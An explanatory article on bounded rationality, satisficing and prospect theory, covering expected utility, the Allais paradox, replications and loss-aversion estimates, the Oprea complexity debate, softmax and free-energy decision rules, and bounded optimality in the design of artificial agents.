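# Bounded rationality, satisficing and prospect theory in the design of artificial agents

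## Expected utility, satisficing and prospect theory

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and computation. The American social scientist Herbert Simon made it and satisficing subjects of study in the 1940s and 1950s. Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that the weight they give an outcome differs from its stated probability, typically being too high when the probability is small.

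Bounded rationality, satisficing and prospect theory began as research on human beings. Designers of artificial agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective, have since used these ideas to simulate people, to build machines that must predict people, and to write the rules by which a machine makes its own choices. The theories differ considerably, but each departs from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

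### Expected utility

An agent facing a risky choice can list the possible outcomes of each option, give every outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), and multiply each number by the outcome's probability. The sum is the option's expected utility:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The x's are the outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the utility function. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective, which here is u.

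The rule goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It left open where the utilities come from and why anyone should accept the rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed both questions in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states their result with three axioms. The ordering axiom requires that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it must rank P at least as high as R. The continuity axiom rules out infinite differences in value, so if Q lies between P and R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q. The independence axiom requires that if an agent likes P at least as much as Q, it must like a coin toss that gives P on heads and R on tails at least as much as the same toss with Q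 in place of P, whatever R is and however biased the coin.

An agent whose preferences obey all three axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility for some function u. The axioms constrain only how its preferences between gambles relate to one another, not what it should want.

The theory also gives a way to measure attitudes to risk. A gamble with a 50% chance of paying $100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value, or average payment over many plays, of $50. An agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. If u(x) = √x, the expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25, because √25 = 5. This agent is risk-averse, because its certainty equivalent is below the expected value. If u(x) = x, the certainty equivalent is $50 and the agent is risk-neutral. If u(x) = x², it is about $71 and the agent is risk-seeking.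 The shape of u alone determines the attitude to risk here, because each utility is weighted by its unmodified probability.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people break the independence axiom. In the usual version, with prizes in millions of dollars, the first choice is between A and B and the second between C and D:

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
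|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose the sure million in A over B, but also choose D over C. Within each pair, the 89% column is the same for both options, so under the independence axiom it should not affect the choice. No utility function fits both preferences, because preferring A to B means that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and preferring D to C means that it is less.

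Professionals also violate independence. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a similar pair of problems to 156 money managers, with payments of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% chose a sure $25,000. In the second, which differed only in a payment common to both options, 77% chose the riskier bet. Overall, 53% made the combination of choices that violates independence.

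In defense of expected utility theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* that economists usually have in mind a restricted version, in which utility attaches only to money and goods. A broader version can cover agents who care about risk or regret. On that view, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing, so the contradiction disappears. The reply seems fair, but the more such feelings the utility function includes, the fewer choices the theory rules out.

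### Search that stops at good enough

In Allais's problem the chooser knows every prize and every probability. Simon's objection to the classical theory concerned the more common case in which the chooser does not. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) lists what the theory requires of choosers. They must attach a definite pay-off to each possible outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. They must also rank all the pay-offs, and know either what will follow from each action or a definite probability for each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity.

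The demands of maximizing expected utility grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Schwarz notes that a robot tracking only 50 independent yes-or-no facts has to distinguish 2⁵⁰ possible states of the world, which is more than a quadrillion. Even an agent with complete information may be unable to work out the best choice in time. Someone offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds will probably fail, despite already knowing all the arithmetic that leads to 181 and 457.

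Simon's alternative first simplifies the pay-offs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, the standard that an option must meet for the agent to accept it. The agent examines actions one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so it does not need to know the remaining options. It also does not need a common unit for unlike goods. For example, a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without working out how much salary a better climate is worth.

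Simon tried a version of satisficing on two middle-game positions in chess. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100. His estimates were rough and covered only two positions, but a reduction this large does not depend on the details.

His other example was the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers that much. One can object that a two-valued pay-off must be wrong, because a rational owner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one after another, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix he worked out the ideal policy for that case, which is to accept an offer only if it exceeds the price the owner can expect from refusing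 it and acting optimally on every later day. Given a final day on which the house is certain to sell, one can compute these thresholds by working backwards.

Satisficing can come very close to the optimum with almost no calculation, but only if the aspiration level is sensible. In an invented example, an owner receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the ideal threshold is $15,000 on the second day and, by the same reasoning, $16,250 on the first. An owner who uses these thresholds gets $16,953 on average. One who holds to $15,000 on both days averages $16,875, only $78 less, while one who holds out for $19,500 averages about $15,460.

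To set ideal acceptance thresholds, a seller would need to know the probability distribution of offers on all future days, which a real seller does not. Simon supposed that the seller instead starts with a high threshold, watches the offers and adjusts it. More generally, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so an agent that keeps failing to find one eventually lowers its standard enough to end the search. Simon's 1956 sequel shifted the focus from the chooser to the environment, whose structure can make simple rules work well.

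Economists soon absorbed the idea of search into the theory Simon was attacking. If searching is costly, a maximiser will search until the expected gain from one more look no longer covers its cost, so stopping early can be optimal. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon granted that satisficing and this kind of optimising are formally equivalent, and even that adaptive aspiration levels might lead to optimal choices in the long run. But he objected that calculating when to stop requires estimates of costs and returns in a situation already too complex to calculate. Schwarz defends the classical rule on the grounds that it specifies which actions a rational agent takes, not how the agent arrives at them. A fielder who keeps a ball at a steady angle of view will catch it without computing its path, and habits and rules of thumb may likewise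 be efficient ways of maximising expected utility. Simon and Schwarz both accept shortcuts, but they disagree about whether to measure them against an optimum that can't be reached. The same question arises whenever someone programs a machine to stop at a good enough option.

### Prospect theory

Simon's agent fails to maximise expected utility because it cannot do the necessary calculations, whereas prospect theory describes departures from expected utility that persist when the calculations are easy. Tversky and Kahneman denied that the effort of thinking could explain these departures. They cited an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Even at those stakes, the students on average valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

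Prospect theory divides a decision into two phases. In the first, framing, the person forms a picture of the options that includes a reference point, often their current situation, from which to count gains and losses. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows why the reference point matters with an example in its section *Prospect Theory*, adapted here. Anthony owns $1 million and Betty owns $4 million. Each can choose between an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million and the certainty of ending up with $2.5 million. If both have the same utility function over wealth, expected utility theory predicts that they will choose the same option. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony, who stands to gain, will take the sure amount, and that Betty, for whom it is a loss of $1.5 million, will gamble. (The textbook sets the sure amount at $2 million, but with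 the standard parameters below, Anthony would then narrowly prefer to gamble too.) Tversky and Kahneman offered no formal theory of framing, so anyone who programs an agent with prospect theory has to supply the reference point.

The second phase, valuation, runs on two formulas. The value function converts a gain or loss of x dollars into subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

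The exponent, being below 1, makes each further dollar count for a little less, in both directions. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the greater weight that people give to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The weighting function converts a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. At these lower values the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flat in the middle. For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance a weight of 42% and a 99% chance a weight of 91%. The step from 99% to certainty therefore adds about nine points, while the step from 10% to 11% adds less than one, which is the asymmetry behind the Allais pattern.

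The parameters are medians from one experiment. Over three sessions, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and took the switching point as the certainty equivalent. The amounts went up to $400. Tversky and Kahneman considered the weighting formula a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Below 5%, people may greatly overweight the chance or ignore it, so the 5.5% figure is less reliable than the others. Researchers dispute how well such numbers apply to other people and other stakes.

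Under these formulas, the $100 gain in the earlier gamble has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.5. A 50% chance of it has a weight of 0.421, so the gamble is worth 0.421 × 57.5 = 24.2. The sure gain with the same value is 24.2^(1/0.88), or about $37, well below the expected value of $50. For a 50% chance of losing $100, the weight is 0.454 and the equivalent sure loss is about $41, so the person would rather gamble than pay the expected loss of $50. The factor 2.25 does not affect this result because it multiplies the values of both the gamble and the sure loss.

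Repeating the calculation for a small, a middling and a large probability gives the following certainty equivalents, shown beside the medians that Tversky and Kahneman measured:

| Gamble | Expected value | From the formulas | Measured median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to gain $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 50% chance to gain $100 | $50 | $37 | $36 |
| 95% chance to gain $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
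| 50% chance to lose $100 | −$50 | −$41 | −$42 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

In the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, people are risk-averse about likely gains and risk-seeking about likely losses, and both attitudes reverse when the probability is small. People then pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a prize or to remove a small risk of a loss, so the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The pattern comes mostly from the weighting function. With the value function alone, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth about $3, less than its expected value of $5. Weighting the 5% probability as 13% raises the figure to $10. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern, though individual choices were noisy.

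The 1979 version of prospect theory transformed each probability separately, which can lead to absurd choices when gambles have many outcomes. Suppose one gamble offers a 20% chance of $100, and another offers a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99. The first dominates the second because it is never worse and sometimes better. But the theory overweights small probabilities, and it gives two 10% chances more total weight than one 20% chance. With the function above, a 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, while two 10% chances have weights of 0.186 each, or 0.37 together. Separate weighting would therefore value the inferior gamble at $32 and the better one at $22. Kahneman and Tversky had avoided this by assuming that people notice and discard plainly dominated options before they evaluate the rest, an assumption that drew criticism.

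Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the 1992 version, removes this problem by ranking the outcomes and applying w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w of the chance of getting at least that much, minus w of the chance of getting strictly more. In the example, $100 still has a weight of 0.186, but $99 has only the remainder, 0.26 − 0.186 = 0.074. The split gamble therefore gains no extra weight, and its certainty equivalent is a few cents below that of the better one. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. The economist John Quiggin had proposed weighting of this kind in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman applied it to gains and losses separately. They acknowledged that, because CPT rules out dominated choices, it cannot explain why people sometimes make them when the dominance is hard to see.

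Tversky and Kahneman illustrated cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with a die game. The player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd, for an average gain of 50 cents. Each result has a probability of about 0.17, but CPT gives extreme outcomes more weight than middling ones. The $6 prize has a weight of 0.24, the $4 prize 0.10 and the $2 prize 0.08, and the worst loss also has a weight above its probability. CPT also applies a factor of 2.25 to losses, so a person with the standard parameters would pay about 60 cents to avoid playing.

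Loss aversion is easiest to see in such mixed gambles. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, the students required a median gain of $202 if they won. The standard parameters together imply about $274. Programmers commonly copy these parameters as a set, but the set matches people's responses to mixed gambles less well than their responses to gambles with only gains or only losses.

### Three roles in a machine

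A designer can use a model like this in three ways. It can determine how a simulated person behaves, such as a customer in an artificial market. It can be a machine's model of a real person whose behaviour the machine has to predict or interpret. Or it can be the machine's own decision rule.

The students found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8. A simulated customer should therefore pay up to $8 to insure against that risk, because people do. A program that advises real customers needs to make the same prediction, but how it uses the prediction depends on its objective. It might try to sell them the policy, or it might tell them that the expected loss is only $5. The $8 figure looks much worse as a decision rule, because a machine that treated a thousand separate risks of this kind as the students did would spend $8,000 to avoid expected losses of $5,000.

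The fact that a theory describes how people choose is therefore not by itself a reason to make machines choose the same way. Tversky and Kahneman offered prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", and they did not think the choices it describes were always rational. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* says that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, and that an agent that deals with people should take account of how they reason. It adds that this does not make prospect theory the best theory for the agent's own choices, and it returns to utility for those. Anyone who wants a loss-averse machine needs some further reason, such as evidence that it does less damage.

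Satisficing is different because Simon meant it partly as advice. He thought that definitions of limited rationality might have normative as well as descriptive value, and might even guide the design of computers. The argument for satisficing rests on limits of information and computation, which machines also have, though their limits differ from ours. Simon expected a computer to score as a genius on some parts of an intelligence test and as a moron on others, and people to show the reverse pattern. A stopping rule that suits a person selling a house may therefore be a poor one for a program that can compare a million offers in a second.

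## How well prospect theory describes people

Kahneman and Tversky based the 1979 version of prospect theory on the answers of students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. The parameters that programmers now copy came from 25 students. A designer who wants an artificial person to behave realistically needs to know whether larger and more varied groups behave the same way, and whether the parameter values replicate as reliably as the general pattern.

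### The 1979 questions in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the original 20 questions, each a choice between two options, and changed only the sums of money. The original respondents had clearly preferred one option in 16 of the 17 questions, and the new respondents, pooled across countries, preferred the same option in 15 of those 16. Within single countries, the original preference reappeared in 247 of 304 cases (81%), but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

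The argument for prospect theory rests mainly on pairs of questions. A single choice rarely contradicts expected utility theory, but Allais showed that a pair can. Of 13 such pairs, 12 replicated in the pooled data and ten replicated in every country. The three less reliable pairs all tested the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses. One of these replicated in only 16% of the countries. Respondents to that pair had split almost evenly over both the gains and the losses, so there was hardly a preference to reverse, but the reflection effect is still the least secure of the original findings.

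Prospect theory could account for 91% of the responses to these pairs and expected utility theory for about 44%. The comparison somewhat favors prospect theory, which is more flexible, because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. Individuals follow prospect theory less closely than populations do. Ruggeri and colleagues counted how often each person made choices that prospect theory allows and expected utility theory forbids, and the most common count was five. Millroth and colleagues used a similar measure on online participants in one country, most of them poor with numbers, and found a most common count of two.

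### The size of loss aversion

The replication by Ruggeri and colleagues tested the direction of people's choices, not the size of any parameter, and they did not claim to have settled the arguments about loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest attempt to measure it, combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. People therefore seem to weight losses about twice as heavily as gains, a little less than the 2.25 Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

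Other ways of selecting the evidence give lower figures. Walasek and colleagues (2018) used only experiments on gambles that mixed gains and losses and for which they could get the raw data, and fitted the same version of CPT to all of them. Their 19 estimates averaged 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) studied how consumers choose between brands and arrived at 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. The table shows what each figure implies for a gamble with a 50% chance of losing $100, if the other standard parameters stay as they were in 1992:

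| Evidence | Loss aversion | Gain needed to accept the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 25 students, 1992 | 2.25 | $274 |
| 607 estimates, many fields | 1.96 | $234 |
| 109 estimates, brand choice | 1.49 | $172 |
| 19 estimates, mixed gambles | 1.31 | $148 |

A simulated investor offered a win of $200 against that loss would refuse in the first two rows and accept in the others.

The narrow interval around 1.955 describes only the uncertainty about the average. Estimates of loss aversion vary much more between studies. In the working paper that preceded the published article, Brown and colleagues (2021) estimated a standard deviation of about 0.74 between papers. The skewed distribution they fitted implies that 95% of papers would have a true value between roughly 0.9 and 3.8, where a value below 1 means that gains count for more than losses. They recorded many features of each study, such as the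 kind of reward and the people who took part, but few of these were strongly related to the size of the estimate. A designer therefore can't simply look up the right value for a particular group, such as farmers or online shoppers.

Some researchers also doubt that loss aversion is a stable trait. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, note that several studies have made it disappear or even reverse by changing the context of the choice. Walasek and Stewart, for example, found that it depends partly on the range of amounts on offer. A loss of $20 may look large when it is the biggest loss in the experiment but modest when other losses run to $40. If that is right, a fitted loss-aversion coefficient depends partly on which gambles the experimenter chose.

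### Odds learned from experience

In the experiments described so far, people mostly read the probabilities. People who have to learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly often choose differently, a difference known as the description-experience gap. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023) write that people seem to overweight rare events when they read about them and underweight them when they learn about them first-hand. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, who carried out a meta-analysis of the research, list several proposed causes, including reliance on small samples, the influence of recent outcomes, and a real difference in how people weight the two kinds of information.

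Small samples alone can lead people to ignore rare outcomes. If an option pays a prize 5% of the time, a person who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the prize. The average observed frequency across many people is still 5%, but most of them never see the prize and will choose as if it did not exist, even if they make sensible use of what they saw.

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Description-Experience Gap* compared four possible causes of the gap. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap alone, and once the experimenters controlled for them, people overweighted rare events even when they learned from experience. Kopsacheilis also found overweighting under both description and experience, though less under experience. The usual claim that experience reverses the weighting curve is therefore probably too strong. People's choices from experience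 underweight the true probability of a rare event, often because they have not encountered it, which does not show that they discount the rare events they have seen.

A program that learns by trial can also miss rare outcomes. If it judges an option on ten attempts, it will usually treat a 5% chance of disaster as no chance, even though nobody programmed a bias into it. Adding the 1992 weighting function to make such a learner more human would be questionable, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted that curve to choices in which people read the odds rather than learning them from experience. Limiting the learner's memory to a handful of past outcomes might be more realistic.

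### The same pattern without risk

Prospect theory attributes the fourfold pattern to the way people weight probabilities. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found much the same pattern in tasks that involved no probabilities. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and ten containing nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the other, which he calls a deterministic mirror, they always received the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. They valued each set by choosing between it and a series of increasing sums of money. Because the mirror involves no risk, no attitude to risk can justify valuing this one at anything other than $22.50.

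The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless mispriced mirrors much as they mispriced lotteries. They overvalued sets with only a few $25 boxes and undervalued sets with many, and did the reverse for losses. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. To measure loss aversion, Oprea used sets in which half the boxes took away $10 and half paid a larger sum. Any sum above $10 made the mirror a sure gain, but on average people demanded considerably more. People who showed the classic pattern more strongly in mirrors also tended to show it more strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62.

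Oprea's explanation is complexity, meaning the effort of working out what something is worth. People avoid this effort by using rough shortcuts, and the resulting errors have the shape that prospect theory describes. Arithmetic does not seem to be the main obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 changed little. Higher stakes did reduce the errors. Among students playing for five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea does not deny that people have real preferences about risk, but he claims that the values they put on lotteries are a poor guide to those preferences.

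In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

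The critics also explained how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose that someone answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25. The average answer will be $12.50, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. Careless answers therefore make people seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. People who are careless about lotteries will also be careless about mirrors, so their errors in the two will be correlated.

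Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the result depends on using the median. Even among participants who made no mistakes, mean valuations of mirrors departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory, and valuations of mirrors still correlated with those of lotteries. He added that he had written the questions to teach the rules rather than to test people, and that the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the median because the mean described hardly anyone. For the mirror with ten boxes of $25, only about 3% of the error-free participants gave a value close to the mean. In a separate comment, Sohn and co-authors (2025) reported that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below ten boxes of $25, and that the others' valuations were much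 closer to expected value.

The critics have shown that Oprea's data are very noisy, which weakens his case that mirrors and lotteries produce the same behaviour. When participants who made no comprehension mistakes misvalued a mirror, even they mostly erred in the direction of prospect theory. Simonsohn attributes this to random answers and to people who still confused mirrors with lotteries, while Oprea attributes it to shortcuts. Experiments in which people choose between two options would help, because random answers there produce an even split rather than a pattern that resembles prospect theory. The results so far conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Simonsohn cites one by Wu in which they treated them quite differently.

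The 1979 questions were also choices between two options, and clear majorities still answer most of them as prospect theory predicts. Careless answering therefore cannot fully explain the theory's success. But it could still distort parameters estimated from a series of sure amounts, which is how Tversky and Kahneman obtained theirs.

Someone who only wants to simulate behaviour may not need to know whether a pattern reflects a preference or a mistake, but the designer of a program that advises people on insurance should care. Selling the policy serves customers who overpay because they dislike the risk, but those who overpay because the calculation was tedious would be better served by seeing the answer.

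### Theories learned from large datasets

Prospect theory came from a few dozen well-chosen problems, and other formulas could also fit them. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to learn the shapes of the theories' functions from the data. A network restricted to the structure of expected utility theory learned a utility function, and one restricted to the structure of prospect theory learned a weighting function as well. The second network predicted choices better, and its curves resembled those Kahneman and Tversky had proposed.

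The best predictions came from networks that did not have to assume, as both theories do, that a person values each gamble independently of the alternative. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. It mixes two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the mixture depends on the pair of gambles. The model thus keeps the components of prospect theory but does not use one fixed set of curves for every problem. The more flexible networks needed a lot of data to outperform prospect theory, so a designer with only a few hundred observations may still do better with the older formulas.

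Plonsky and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning*, combined a learning algorithm with a different theory, called BEAST, which has no weighting function. It assumes that people respond to an option's expected value and to a small number of imagined outcomes, some of them distorted, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely or by expecting the worst. Treating outcomes as equally likely gives rare ones too much weight, so BEAST can still reproduce overweighting. As people get feedback, the theory relies more on outcomes they have seen, and rare events lose influence.

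When Plonsky and colleagues gave BEAST's predictions and its main ingredients to the learning algorithm, the combination predicted better than neural networks trained on the gambles alone, including on the dataset Peterson and colleagues collected. It also did better than dozens of earlier behavioural models, including versions of prospect theory. Psychological theory evidently remains useful even with thousands of problems to learn from, though prospect theory is not necessarily the most useful one. Both projects mainly predicted the share of people who choose each option, which is easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

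### Parameters for an artificial person

The direction of the main effects is a reasonable starting point for a simulated person who reads about simple gambles. The fixed parameter values from 1992 are a weak default, partly because people differ so much. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median loss aversion of a group, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, which indicates that a few people with very high estimates pull the mean up. A simulated crowd in which everyone has the 1992 loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 would contain neither these people nor the many who weigh losses only slightly more than gains. Drawing each agent's coefficient from a skewed distribution would fit the data better, although some of the extreme estimates are probably noise.

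The task affects the estimates at least as much. When Oprea elicited valuations with a different standard method, loss aversion weakened and the fourfold pattern changed shape. Switching methods changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Probability-weighting parameters also depend on whether people read the odds or learn them from experience, and researchers have fitted a reversed weighting curve to players of patrol games. A designer should therefore estimate the parameters from people doing the task the agent will simulate, allow for inconsistent choices, and test the fit on problems not used in the estimation. If no such data exist, running the simulation with loss aversion at 1, 1.3, 2 and 3 will at least show whether the result depends on that parameter.

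## Agents that compute little, choose noisily or stop at good enough

Prospect theory reproduces the effects of people's mental limits without representing the limits themselves. Designers can also start from the limits. They can build an agent that weighs the effort of thinking against the better choices it brings, look for the best program that a particular machine can run, or build an agent that stops searching once it finds a good enough option.

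### Paying for thought

Suppose an agent has a default policy, a habitual way of choosing that gives each action a the probability p₀(a). By thinking, it can move to a better policy p, but moving further costs more. One measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)]

This is zero if the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The agent picks the policy that maximises

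F(p) = Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and β is a positive number that is high when thinking is cheap. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive this objective, which they call free energy after a similar quantity in physics, from assumptions about the cost of search.

The probabilities must add up to 1. Calculus handles this constraint with an extra constant λ, and at the maximum the following holds for every action:

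U(a) − (1/β)(log[p(a)/p₀(a)] + 1) − λ = 0

So log[p(a)/p₀(a)] equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Taking exponentials gives the softmax rule:

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. F has a single peak, so this policy maximizes it.

As an example, take a delivery robot that can use route A, B or C, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0. Out of habit it mostly uses B:

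| Policy | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 2.12 |
| β = 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% | 2.89 |

At β = 0.5, the robot avoids C most of the time but still chooses its habitual route more often than the best one. At β = 3, it nearly always takes A. The remaining randomness raises F. Always taking A would give an expected utility of 3, minus a penalty of 0.54 for the extra precision, for a total of 2.46. The softmax policy scores 2.50 after its own penalty.

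If the default probability p₀ is the same for every action, it cancels out and each action's probability is proportional to exp(βU(a)). This is the standard form of quantal response, a noisy choice rule that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. Better routes are then always more likely, and with β = 0.5 the robot would take A 55% of the time, B 33% and C 12%. With unequal defaults, a worse route can be more likely, as the table shows, and the rule is no longer strictly a quantal response.

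McKelvey and Palfrey instead proposed that people try to pick the best option but misjudge each payoff by a random amount. For one common distribution of errors, this leads to the same formula. Researchers who fit β to people's choices, as some have done for attackers in security games, therefore can't tell from the fit whether the people were saving effort or making errors.

An agent can follow the softmax rule without listing all its options. In rejection sampling, which Ortega and colleagues describe, the agent draws an action from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The robot would need 1.8 draws on average at β = 0.5 and 4.4 at β = 3.

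The savings are much larger when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged one-third. Under their formulas, an agent with β = 10 looks at about 19 options on average and gets a utility of about 0.89. With β = 100 it looks at about 200 and gets 0.99. Ten million options with the same spread of utilities would take no longer. However, the agent needs to know U*. If the robot sets it one unit too high at β = 3, it still chooses correctly but needs 20 times as many draws. If it sets U* too low, it accepts poor actions too readily.

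It is less clear that KL divergence measures how much computation a choice takes. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses it to represent every resource, on the grounds that using more of any resource goes with processing more information. But if an agent starts with no preference among 1,000 numbers and settles on one, the divergence is about ten bits, whether that number is the first on the list or the only solution to a very hard equation. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an early statement of the approach, left the connection with computing time and memory to future work.

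An agent that decides how much to think also faces a regress, because that decision itself takes computation, as does deciding how much computation to use for it, and so on. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the agent works on its problem until something interrupts it at a time it cannot predict. Its choices look to an observer like a deliberate trade-off between utility and effort, although the agent never calculated one.

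### The best program for the machine

The designer can also avoid the regress by doing the calculation in advance. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed that an agent should run the program that does best on its machine in the environments it will face, a property they called bounded optimality. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environments E, the bounded-optimal program is the l with the highest V among those M can run.

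Expected utility theory evaluates actions, which makes it a poor guide to how long to think. Schwarz gives the example of an agent that can turn left, turn right, or first calculate which turn is better. If calculating takes time or effort, one of the turns will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate, so an ideal agent would take it. A real agent may not know which turn that is. Bounded optimality compares whole programs instead, and a program that calculates first can do better than one that doesn't.

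Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with an automated mail sorter. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a fast routine reads an address in 0.1 seconds and is right 90% of the time, while a careful routine takes 0.4 seconds and is right 99% of the time. Half the letters must be sorted within 0.2 seconds and the other half within 0.5. The careful routine alone sorts only 49.5% of the letters correctly, because it never finishes the rushed ones in time. The fast routine alone sorts 90% correctly. Running the fast routine first, then the careful one if time allows, sorts 94.5% correctly, the best of the three. On a machine four times as fast, the careful routine finishes every letter in time and sorts 99% correctly on its own.

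Finding the best program can be harder than finding the best action, and Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for fairly simple kinds of machine. They therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on hard enough problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. Such a program wastes at most a fixed share of the machine's speed.

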